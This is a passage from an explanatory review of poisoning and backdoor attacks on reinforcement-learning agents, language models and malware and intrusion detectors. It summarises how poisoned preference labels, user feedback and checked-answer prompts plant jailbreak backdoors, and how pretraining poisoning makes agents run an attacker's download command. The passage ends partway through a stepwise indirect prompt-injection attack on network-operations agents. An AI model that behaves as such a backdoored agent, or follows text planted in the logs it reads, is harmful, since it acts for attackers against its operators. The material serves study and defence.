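| Task | SleeperNets: obeys trigger | SleeperNets: normal score | TrojDRL: obeys trigger | TrojDRL: normal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100% | 99% | 57% | 91% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 97% | 87% | 81% |
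| Bitcoin trading | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Car Racing | 100% | 97% | 73% | 27% |
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 98% |
| Qbert | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Fixed rewards did well in the Atari games that researchers had used before, but worse in most of the other tasks. In Car Racing, the agent kept only about a quarter of its normal score, a drop that any ordinary test would reveal. The formula above is only part of the reason for SleeperNets' success. In Highway Merge, the attack still worked almost every time when the researchers switched off the $\gamma V(s')$ term, a result they credit to rewriting episodes after they finish.

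Adaptive rewards can be very large, so a range check might expose them, as it might the heavy penalties in the previous section. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that defenders could look for such outliers.

### How language models get their rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining) and then train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each response a score $r$. It does this by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for moving too far from where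 it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and directly trains the language model to make chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can replace human judgement. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the checker gives 1 to an answer with the right result, or to code that passes its tests, and 0 to the others. A common method called GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group:

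$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every word of an answer more or less likely according to that answer's single number. If all eight answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Poisoned preference labels

A company may hire thousands of people to compare a model's responses, and some of them could be attackers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker who adds a secret word to harmful requests and always marks the more harmful response as better. The attacker hopes the finished model will obey any harmful request containing the word.

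A small amount of poisoned data was enough to corrupt the reward model. Before poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the safer response the higher score in 73% of test pairs, with or without the secret word. After the researchers poisoned 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the data, this fell to 43% when the word was present. With 5% poisoned, it fell to 28%. When the word was absent, accuracy stayed at about 74% despite the poisoning.

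The language model was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. The backdoor appeared in the finished model only when about 5% of the data were poisoned, an amount that Rando and Tramèr think may be impractical for a real attacker. In the last stage of training, the attacker no longer chooses or labels responses, so the language model has to write a harmful response itself before the reward model can reward it. A model that has learned from harmless conversations probably does this rarely. Narrower attacks were easier, and poisoning 3% of the data was enough for a backdoor that worked mainly on requests about murder.

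An attacker may need to poison more than 5% of the preference data. Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned conversations in the supervised fine-tuning data, though they report that the attack works without this. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues tested the stages separately, using newer models and an ordinary sentence as the trigger. Poisoning 5% of the preference data alone had almost no effect on the finished model. Poisoning the fine-tuning data alone also failed, but poisoning both worked in the larger models. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore miss an attack that works only when both are poisoned.

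### Thumbs-up from ordinary users

Some companies also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down users give a chatbot's responses. A user controls the prompt and the rating, but doesn't write the response. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that gets around this limit. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up only when it produces the false one. The choice is random because training can't reinforce a response the model never gives, and changes little if the model already gives it every time.

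The researchers used this method to teach a 7-billion-parameter model about an invented animal, the "wag". Of the 2,000 training examples, 10% were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback. The model's rate of choosing the false claim in a multiple-choice question rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker's prompts also included the question "What is a Wag?". For invented financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. It was still 73% when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, so a large amount of honest feedback did not weaken the attack much.

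But the false facts did much worse on open questions, the kind most users ask. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original knowledge. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of its answers. Insecure code was the exception, with 200 poisoned examples enough to make 60% of the model's programs skip a check that a website is genuine. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a fact that contradicts what it knows.

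They also describe the effect under DPO as comparable, but the false claim appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Unlike a backdoor, this attack has no trigger and changes the answers that all users get. That makes it more harmful if it works, but also easier to notice.

### Right answers with something added

A checker that looks only at the final result can reward an answer that contains harmful content before it. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied this in decentralised training, where computers with different owners write answers, share them and learn from the shared set. An attacker submits answers that have the right result but also contain unwanted content. Because the training algorithm, GRPO, gives each answer a single score, the other models learn the unwanted content along with the solution.

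When one of four computers was malicious, the honest models copied an irrelevant phrase into almost all of their answers within about 40 rounds of training. Other attacks taught them to write that 2 + 2 = 5 in about 90% of the relevant cases and, in more than half of their programs, to load a code library that an attacker might control. An attack that submitted correct but very long answers more than doubled the length of the honest models' answers, which would make the models more expensive to run.

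The researchers tried two defences. In the first, each computer rejected any answer containing a word to which its own model gave a very low probability. This stopped the phrase and the code library, but not the false sum, because "5" is a fairly plausible word after "2 + 2 =". In the second, a larger language model judged each answer. This stopped the same two attacks, and the honest models eventually unlearned the false sum, but the judge also rejected about a quarter of good, honest solutions. Neither defence stopped the long answers. The researchers did not test either defence against an attacker who knew about it.

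### Can checked answers be poisoned when the checker is honest?

In *Backdoors in RLVR* (April 2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues describe a backdoor planted through training prompts. They added about 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, about 2% of the data, and did not change the checker. In June 2026, Sanderson and colleagues called GRPO with a checker "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", since no outside preference labels enter the training. They set aside the attack by Blagoev and colleagues by assuming that one trusted organisation runs all the computers, but the backdoor works under that assumption.

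Each poisoned prompt combines the trigger, a harmful request and an ordinary problem whose answer the checker knows. The attacker arranges the prompt so that a model that refuses the request also fails to solve the problem and gets a reward of 0, while a model that complies can solve it and get 1. If two of eight responses comply and solve the problem and the other six refuse, normalising the rewards within the group gives the two +1.73 and the refusals −0.58, the same as if the six had got the maths wrong. The checker works as intended, but the model learns to comply when a prompt contains the trigger.

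Both papers can be right because they are about different inputs. Training on checked answers removes the preference labels, so an attacker can't falsify them. But the problems still often come from public collections, which an attacker may be able to add to. Robustness to preference poisoning therefore doesn't imply robustness to poisoning in general.

Guo and colleagues tested five models on three kinds of problem. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses when the trigger was present, and their average scores on ordinary maths benchmarks.

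| Model | Harmful, clean maths training | Harmful, poisoned maths | Harmful, poisoned science | Harmful, poisoned coding | Maths score, clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.5% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% | 62.1 / 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% | 64.7 / 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.2% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% | 68.5 / 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 21.3 / 21.2 |
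| Llama3-8B | 10.7% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% | 37.9 / 38.1 |

Poisoning barely changed the maths scores, and when the trigger was absent, safety scores stayed within one point of those after clean training. A developer who compared these scores would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

The attack has practical limits. Its trigger is a long set of instructions, which a filter could find more easily than a single word. The attacker must also choose the prompts carefully. When the researchers skipped testing candidate prompts on other models, success on one benchmark fell from 59% to 9%.

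### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Safety training sometimes appears to remove a backdoor. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, the fine-tuned model obeyed more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. After preference training on clean data, the rate was close to zero in every model they tested.

They conclude that this training switches the backdoor off without erasing it, because the attack works when both stages are poisoned but not when only one is. Their experiments don't quite establish this. In the successful attacks the preference training was itself poisoned, so the backdoor may never have been off. When they put a round of clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned preference training, the later poisoning did not restore the backdoor. Clean training may therefore have weakened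 the backdoor more than they suggest.

Hu, Hu and colleagues' *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) reports a much more worrying result. It studies an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The attacker could only add documents to the pretraining text, as someone might by posting them on the web. These documents stated as fact that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The researchers trained models from scratch on this text, then put them through fine-tuning, DPO and training on checked answers, all with clean data.

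One trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular company. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, gave the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end of training. Fine-tuning made the backdoor usable by teaching the model the format in which agents issue commands. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never gave the command, and they scored about the same as clean models on ordinary tasks.

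The trigger is less reliable than the 92.7% suggests. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each try, an 8% chance would be enough to produce that figure. That is still serious for an agent that many people use every day, since the attacker needs only one success. The attacker also doesn't have to deliver this trigger, because the company's own computers contain such paths. A string of rare symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts.

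The attack's success also depends on the amount of poison. Here, 0.1% is roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, but that figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not test such small amounts with the file paths.

Clean preference training may have had such different effects in the two studies because the backdoors did different things. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made the model obey harmful requests, which safety training directly discourages. The other backdoor made the model type a command only when a certain file path appeared, which safety training on conversations does little to discourage. Hu and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Hubinger and colleagues, in which backdoors deliberately trained into language models survived safety training.

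It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack's success rate with the file paths rose from 13% in the smallest model to 93% in the largest. Among the Qwen models that Guo and colleagues tested, the largest was the least vulnerable, and Rando and Tramèr found no clear effect of size. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

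### Finding a backdoor

A defender who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to guess it, since there are nearly 12 million possible strings of just five letters. One method, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that pushes a network towards the same output whatever the input. Kiourti and colleagues found that it recovered something close to their trigger patch when the backdoor always caused one action, but found four different patterns, all wrong, when the backdoor caused random actions.

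Another method, which groups a network's internal responses and looks for a suspicious group, also failed on their agents. The patched frames were too rare to form a group, and even when the researchers raised their share to 10% of the sample, they fell into the same group as normal frames. Using three groups instead of two separated them, but a defender who didn't already know which frames had the patch could not have known that three was the right number.

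How well a defence works against a backdoor in a language model depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Guo and colleagues tested two defences, CleanGen and CROW, on a model with 3 billion parameters. Before the defences, a backdoor planted by supervised fine-tuning and one planted through checked answers each worked on more than two thirds of harmful requests. With the defences, the fine-tuning backdoor worked on 24% to 29% of requests, while the other still worked on 57% to 61%.

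Developers can also plant a backdoor themselves to see how vulnerable their training is. They usually pick the poisoned examples at random, which can make the training look much safer than it would be against an attacker who chose them carefully. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, ran supervised fine-tuning with the same model, clean data and number of poisoned examples each time, and found that the attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they chose. There are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose 9 examples from 900, so nobody can try them all. Their method learns from a few hundred trial runs to predict which sets will work, and it raised the success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the best methods that score each example separately.

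Since searching the data and the model is so unreliable, Hu and colleagues recommend checking what an agent does. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must eventually issue the harmful command, and a monitor could block it or ask a person to confirm it. They did not test this defence. It also suits some backdoors better than others. Downloading and running an unknown program is conspicuous, but a monitor has nothing to block when an agent defending a network leaves an infected computer alone.

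## Malware and intrusion detectors that keep retraining

To poison a detector, attackers must influence its training data. Malware authors can usually do this because security companies train their detectors on programs found in the wild, many of which malware authors wrote. Detectors also go out of date, so the companies keep collecting new programs and retraining, which gives attackers more chances to influence what the detectors learn.

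### Why malware data drift

New families of malware, or groups of related programs, appear all the time. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) used Windows malware from March to December 2024. In each month's collection, 27% to 50% of the families had been absent the month before, although some may have been older families returning.

Harmless software changes as well. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android apps from 2008 to 2020, points to changes in Android's functions and in the way developers build ordinary apps. Malware authors also disguise their code, sometimes so that every copy looks different. All of these changes can lower a detector's accuracy, but only the disguises are adversarial shift. A company can't tell from the drop in accuracy alone which change is responsible.

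### Testing in time order

For years, published tests hid much of this problem. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, re-examined two well-known Android malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall $R$ (the share of malware that the detector flags):

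$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The detectors DREBIN and MaMaDroid scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the apps were split at random into training and test sets, the method most researchers used. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

Randomly splitting the data puts at least one member of most malware families into the training set, which makes the rest of each family easy to recognise. A detector in real use has no examples of families that have yet to appear. Some researchers had also taken their malware and harmless apps from different years, so a classifier could score well by recognising an app's age.

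The share of malware in the test set also affects the F1 score. If 90% of the apps are malware, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.95. If 10% are malware, which is closer to the real share on Android, the same detector's F1 score is 0.18. With 90% malware in both training and testing, DREBIN and MaMaDroid had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 even when trained on older apps and tested on newer ones, about the same as flagging everything.

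The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even when they are retrained on newer apps.

### The altered program must still run

A malware detector usually classifies a list of features that other software extracts from a program, such as the permissions the program requests. An attacker can easily calculate which features to change, but there may be no working program that has the resulting list. Attackers who alter images don't have this problem, because a picture with changed pixels is still a picture.

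Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the extraction as a function $\varphi(z) = x$, which turns a program $z$ into features $x$. An attack on the features looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the classifier accept $x + \delta$. A real attacker needs an altered program $z'$ with $\varphi(z')$ close to $x + \delta$, and $\varphi$ generally has no inverse that would supply one. The altered program must also meet four conditions:

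1. The attacker must have a way to make the change automatically. Adding code is often possible where removing it is not.
2. The program must still do its work. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the attacker has to rely on tests.
3. The program must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
4. The change must survive routine processing, such as a tool that deletes unused code.

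One earlier attack failed the fourth condition. It added entries to the list of permissions and components that every Android app declares, and a defender could undo this by looking for permissions the app never used.

These conditions make attacks harder, but they also remove the need to keep changes small, which normally limits attacks on images. A malware author can add a lot of code as long as the program still works. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that automatically transplants code from one app into another. The transplanted code brings unwanted features with it, called side-effect features, which the attack has to take into account. In tests on a collection of 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both DREBIN and a version hardened against attack, and took only a few minutes per app on average.

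### Getting past the drift detector

Companies that maintain a malware detector typically repeat the same cycle. Software looks for programs unlike those in the training data, human analysts label a selection of them, and developers retrain the detector. Labelling is the bottleneck because an analyst may have to take a program apart by hand or run it in isolation.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, studied attacks on this whole process. In their scenario, a company's analysts check the 500 most unusual programs in a month's collection of 6,212 Windows programs or 4,103 Android apps. To succeed, malware must fool the classifier and stay out of those 500. The attacker knows a tenth of the training data and designs the attack on substitute models.

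The classifier alone was easy to fool, even though the attacker could alter only 17 of the 2,381 features in the Windows data, since changing the others might have broken the program. With features scaled from 0 to 1, the success rate rose from 78% to 100% as the largest allowed change rose from 0.25 to 0.75.

Larger changes sometimes made it harder to get past the drift detector. One of the two that Yang and colleagues tested, CADE, compresses each program's features into a short list of numbers and measures its distance $d_i(x)$ from the centre of each class $i$, harmless or malicious. It then calculates

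$$A_i(x) = \frac{|d_i(x) - \tilde d_i|}{b\,\tilde d_i}$$

where $\tilde d_i$ is the median distance for training programs in that class and $b$ is a constant. A program's drift score is the smaller of its two values of $A_i$, so a program looks unusual only if it fits neither class. Large changes pushed malware well across the classifier's boundary, but they also created combinations of features that the training data did not contain. CADE placed such programs far from the harmless centre, and the combined success rate fell.

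The other drift detector, Transcendent, measures how far a program lies from the boundary between the classes. If 60% of harmless training programs fit their class no better than a new program does, the new program's credibility as a harmless program is 0.6. If the equivalent figure for malware is 5%, its confidence is 0.95. Transcendent multiplies the two, giving 0.57 here, and sends the programs with the lowest products to the analysts. Malware that has moved far onto the harmless side of the boundary gets a high product however odd it looks otherwise, so large changes worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. Running both detectors might therefore make evasion harder, although Yang and colleagues did not test this.

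Because analysts check a fixed number of programs, an attacker could also fill their whole list by submitting 500 harmless but very strange ones, and less unusual malware would go unchecked.

### Feeding the next round of training

An attacker may also want the analysts to select a program for labeling. Companies collect new samples from shared platforms where anyone can upload files. In the poisoning attack that Yang and colleagues tested, the attacker adds a backdoor trigger, here a pattern of feature changes, to harmless programs and uploads them. The analysts correctly label these programs harmless, so checking the labels more carefully would not help. After retraining, the detector may treat the pattern as a sign of harmless software and accept malware that contains it.

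On the Windows data, 100 poisoned programs were enough for all malware with the trigger to fool the retrained classifier, but the poisoning added nothing because the same changes had already fooled the original classifier every time. With a weaker trigger, 1,000 poisoned programs raised the attack's success rate from 78% to 86%. On the Android data, 4,000 poisoned apps raised it from 72% to 88%.

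Adding more poisoned programs could also weaken the attack. CADE's network must reconstruct each program from its compressed description, so it has to keep similar programs apart. When many poisoned programs crowd around the centre of the harmless class, the network learns to move them outwards, and malware with the trigger moves with them. In one Windows test, with a network that compressed each program to eight numbers, going from 100 to 1,000 poisoned programs raised the malware's average anomaly score for the harmless class from 504 to 1,016. With a network that used 128 numbers, more poison lowered the score on the Windows data but raised it on the Android data.

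Yang and colleagues assumed that every new training sample came from the attacker. This isolates the effect of the poison but gives the attacker more control than a real one could expect. They also altered lists of features without building the corresponding programs. For Android, they allowed the attacker to add any of 16,978 features, so those success rates are probably too high.

### Are fresher models harder to attack?

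Retraining helps a detector recognise new malware. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* tested whether it also makes the detector harder to fool, using seven kinds of classifier. Some learned from static features, such as the permissions an app requests, and others from dynamic features, which count an app's requests to the operating system while it runs. The researchers designed the attacks on a simple substitute model, then tried them on the classifiers.

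The table shows the results for static features. "Attack success" is the share of correct decisions that the attack reversed.

| Apps run on | Training data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulator | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% |
| Emulator | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% |
| Emulator | All years so far, smaller sample | 80.5% | 53.9% | 28.8% |
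| Emulator | Latest three years | 80.7% | 50.8% | 29.8% |
| Real phone | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| Real phone | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| Real phone | All years so far, smaller sample | 86.5% | 64.2% | 18.8% |
| Real phone | Latest three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 27.8% |

The paper's text concludes that retraining reduces attack success, but its figures show higher attack success under every form of retraining, with both static and dynamic features. Accuracy under attack mostly improved with static features, but both it and ordinary accuracy fell with dynamic features.

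The last two columns are also hard to reconcile. An attack that reverses 22% of correct decisions can't lower accuracy by more than 22 points, yet the first row shows a fall of 31. The columns may cover different samples or use different kinds of average. The study is therefore poor evidence that retraining protects against attack, and it does not prove that retraining makes attacks easier.

Models that were never updated became less accurate under attack as the gap between training and test years grew. Much of this decline was ordinary drift, since the models also made more mistakes without an attack. With static features, the median attack success was almost the same as in the year of training. A second attack method never succeeded, mainly because rounding the features to valid values removed most of its changes, so its failure does not show that the models were robust. The researchers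 did not build working apps.

Li and colleagues studied AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to cope with drift. It converts each program into an image and classifies the image. Every month it trains on a fixed set of older programs and 500 newly labelled ones, and learns features that look alike in both groups.

An attacker who knew everything about the model and could slightly change any pixel in a program's image evaded it every time, but the altered image might not correspond to a working program. A more realistic test used MalGuise, which produces working programs by rerouting some of a program's internal calls and adding instructions that do nothing. It needs only the detector's score for each attempt. MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time against AdvDA, but more than 90% of the time against MalConv, a detector that reads a program's raw bytes and does not adapt.

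Regular updates may not explain the difference. The researchers mainly credit AdvDA's image network, which is not very sensitive to small local changes, and the way it compresses its input into features common to old and new programs. They did not test the same network without the updates.

AdvDA also missed about 30% of unaltered malware. If MalGuise succeeds on 13% of the remaining 70%, it raises the share of malware missed by only about 9 percentage points. The increase could be larger, because the researchers attacked only malware that all nine versions of the detector recognised, which was probably the easiest to detect.

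Those versions included several trained on attacks:

| Training | Small pixel changes succeed | Larger pixel changes succeed | MalGuise succeeds | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Small pixel changes | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Larger pixel changes | 1.2% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
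| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training on one kind of attack gave little or no protection against the other. The last version resisted MalGuise best, but it missed more than two thirds of ordinary malware.

### Telling an attack from ordinary drift

A company that knew an attacker had caused a shift could investigate before training on the new samples. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) point out in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* that in an attack only the malicious samples change, and they change in response to the classifier in use. Their Predict-Detect framework uses this pattern by hiding from the attacker part of what the defender knows.

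Suppose every program has two features, with values (1, 1) for harmless programs and (0, 0) for malware. If the classifier uses both, an attacker who probes it will learn to send (1, 1), which is identical to harmless software. If it uses only the first, the attacker learns that this feature must be 1, but probing reveals nothing about the second. The next malware may well have values (1, 0). If so, a second classifier that uses only the other feature, and whose outputs are secret, will disagree with the first.

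The framework keeps a running rate of disagreement:

$$D_t = \lambda D_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the classifiers disagree on sample } t]$$

With $\lambda = 499/500$, each new sample has a weight of 1/500. An alarm goes off when $D_t$ differs from its normal value by more than three standard deviations, and the defender then labels a batch of samples to check whether accuracy has dropped. If disagreement is normally 5%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the alarm level is 8%. An attack that raises disagreement to 30% would reach that level after about 64 samples. A patient attacker who sends fewer malicious samples and raises disagreement only to 6% would usually stay below it.

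Sethi and Kantardzic simulated one attack on each of four datasets, including phishing websites and records of mouse movements. Without updates, the classifiers' accuracy over the whole test was 69% to 74%. With Predict-Detect, it was 85% to 97%, using labels for only 2.5% to 5% of samples. A system given every correct label reached 94% to 98%. An older method, which monitors inputs that the classifier labels with low confidence, never raised an alarm.

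The comparison was somewhat unfair to the older method. The simulated attackers discarded samples likely to make a classifier unsure, the kind the older method is designed to detect, but did nothing to avoid the hidden classifier. A malware author can also download harmless programs and copy their features without any probing, to the extent that the malware still works.

Hiding features makes a classifier easier to evade initially, because it then uses only half of them. In a companion paper, *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argue that this can be worth accepting. A very strict classifier forces attackers to imitate harmless data closely, so the defender may be unable to detect a successful attack or retrain against it.

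Poisoned samples can look as unfamiliar as drifting samples, such as genuine new malware. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) add increasing amounts of noise to a sample and watch how the model's output changes. They tested this on network intrusion and Android malware detectors that an attacker had already poisoned. The output changed differently enough for poisoned and drifting samples to give what they call strong signals, though they describe the results as preliminary. Methods designed to detect only one kind of sample did not detect the other well enough. An attacker who knew about the noise test could look for a trigger that makes the output change as it does for drifting samples.

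### When attacker and defender take turns

Most of these experiments stop after one move by the attacker and one by the defender. In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) have the attacker and defender alternate, using recorded network traffic. The attacker learns to alter malicious packets so that an intrusion detector accepts them, for example by changing how long a packet may travel before routers discard it. The defender learns how best to update the detector. The attacker then trains again against the updated detector.

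The paper reports a 30% gain in accuracy after two or three updates with only 25 to 30 samples each. The gain shrinks once the attacker responds. On CIC-IDS 2017, a standard collection of network traffic, one attacker cut the original detector's accuracy from 97% to 64%. The updated detector started at 92%, and a renewed attack lowered it to 78%, still 14 points higher than the original detector's accuracy under attack.

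Updating the detector did not help on newer traffic from household devices. The same kind of attacker lowered the original detector's accuracy from 98% to 68% and the updated detector's from 86% to 68%. Against two other attackers, the updated detector did slightly worse than the original. As the definition of $Q_f$ would suggest, a detector's success against the last attack did not reliably predict its success against the next.

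### Models that adjust to unlabelled data

Labels can take hours or weeks to arrive, so some systems adjust to incoming data without waiting for them. Researchers call this test-time adaptation when it happens while the model is in use. It removes the human check, and an attacker can influence the model just by sending it data.

Attackers can exploit even a simple adjustment. Suppose a monitor allows for busy days by flagging any of 100 computers that sends at least 300 megabytes more than the group's average. The average is normally 200 megabytes, so the alarm level is 500. An intruder who makes one infected computer send an extra 10,000 megabytes of junk raises the average to 300 and the alarm level to 600. The monitor flags that computer, but another can now send 550 megabytes of stolen files unnoticed. Using the median instead of the average would defeat this trick.

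Other systems retrain on their own predictions, a method called pseudo-labelling. Suppose a detector gives each program a score, with an average of 2 for harmless programs and 8 for malware, and accepts programs that score below the midpoint, 5. Every week it recalculates the harmless average from the programs it has just accepted, but keeps the malware average at 8. An attacker submits malware that scores just under 5. If this makes up half of the accepted programs, the harmless average rises to about 3.5 and the threshold to about 5.75. The next week, the attacker submits malware that scores just under the new threshold, which raises it again.

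The line eventually levels off, at 6 if the attacker always supplies half of the accepted programs and at about 5.16 if the attacker always supplies a tenth. The danger is therefore greatest where harmless samples are scarce, such as in a new file format. An analyst could also expose the attack by checking a few of the accepted programs, because the attacker's programs really are malware. The same check would not catch the poisoned programs in Yang and colleagues' experiment, which are harmless.

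In Rivas and colleagues' experiment, the defender could choose between pseudo-labelling and three methods that used true labels. Pseudo-labelling had by far the lowest average reward, −4.66, compared with 0.22 for labelling the samples the detector was least sure about and 0.15 for labelling recent samples at random. The defender chose pseudo-labelling less and less as training went on. But the reward also included a penalty of up to 10 points for using a large share of the training data. An update that used 47% of the data and left accuracy unchanged would score about −4.7, so the low reward does not prove that pseudo-labelling made the detector less accurate.

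Choosing the least certain samples for labelling works poorly when the detector is confidently wrong, because few samples qualify and the detector learns little from the attack. Rivas and colleagues recommend that organisations short of time label a few samples chosen at random instead, and found that as few as 20 could be surprisingly effective. Random choice also gives an attacker no selection rule to exploit.

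## Planted text and logs read by agents that run networks

Writing to a company's logs is much easier than poisoning a malware detector, which requires getting programs into its training data. When someone requests a page that doesn't exist, a web server usually records the request, including the address. After a failed login, it may record the attempted username. An attacker can put a whole sentence in either place, and anyone who later investigates the errors will come across it.

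Logs are one kind of telemetry, the data that a computer system records about itself. Other kinds are metrics, such as error counts over time, and traces, which follow a request from one program to the next. A network defender observes the network through its telemetry, so an outsider who sends faulty requests changes the defender's observations. The limits on this attack are unusual, because the outsider can add entries but can't edit or delete existing ones.

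The effect of planted text depends on whether the agent reads the logs directly. The program in our company network receives only one bit per computer, so a sentence planted in a username field is lost when other software converts the logs into bits. If a language model reads the logs itself, it receives the full sentence.

### Defenders that learn from alerts

Attacks on reinforcement learning defenders tend to start from inside the network. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues emulated a network of 100 computers. The attacker starts with a few compromised machines and spreads towards a critical server. The defender learns when to isolate a machine, reconnect one or move the server. While the defender trains, the attacker makes some clean machines look infected and some infected ones look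 clean.

The attacker sees only a third or a half of the network and can't read the defender's estimates of future reward, so they train a substitute defender on the part they see. If $s'$ is the true new state and $a'$ is the best action there, the attacker picks the false readings $\delta$ that make $a'$ look as bad as possible to the substitute:

$$\delta = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \hat{Q}(s' + \delta,\ a')$$

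In the strongest version, the attacker could falsify up to four readings per step, chosen from ten computers. The trained defender then lost the server in almost every experiment. Without tampering, the best policy protected the server and kept 82 of the 100 computers connected to it. The attack also worked when the defender and the substitute used different learning algorithms.

The researchers' defence runs the same search in reverse, looking for the readings that, if reversed, would most improve the estimate for the action that now looks best. It then trains on the corrected readings. With this defence, the average share of experiments in which the defender lost the server fell below 30%, even when the defender guessed the number of false readings wrongly. The defence did little harm when there was no attack, but it slowed training considerably.

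Han and colleagues gave the attacker a considerable advantage by running the attack without restrictions and choosing the ten computers it falsified most often. A real intruder might not control any of those ten. But the attacker did not know about the defence and did not try to get around it.

*Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues, 2021) describes FARLAND, a system for training and testing network defenders under varied conditions. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) attributes FARLAND to researchers at MITRE, a US research organisation, and the US National Security Agency. Their work also covers poisoning through telemetry. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues point out in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026) that this work assumes a highly privileged attacker, such as one already running remote-control malware on the target.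 They say the same of a 2025 study by Burbano and colleagues, in which an attacker who has compromised part of the network steers the defender by altering or inventing logs and alerts.

These defenders can also fail when no one falsifies their readings. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, report that an agent trained on the CAGE 2 network did worse when they listed the same computers in a different order. They also note that attackers, defenders and ordinary users change a network's layout as they act. An intruder who cuts off part of the network may therefore confuse the defender by accident.

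### An outsider who supplies the diagnosis

Some companies now use language-model agents to keep their systems running. An alert activates the agent, which reads the telemetry, works out what went wrong, and either recommends or carries out a repair. An attacker can try to steer the agent by planting text in material it will later read, a technique called indirect prompt injection.

The attacker in Pasquini and colleagues' study has no account on the system and doesn't know which model or agent the company uses. The attack works in five steps:

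1. The attacker explores the public website to find places that accept input and to learn what software it runs.
2. They send many faulty requests containing text that gives a false cause for the errors and suggests a harmful repair.
3. The system records some of this text in its telemetry, and the burst of errors sets off an alert.
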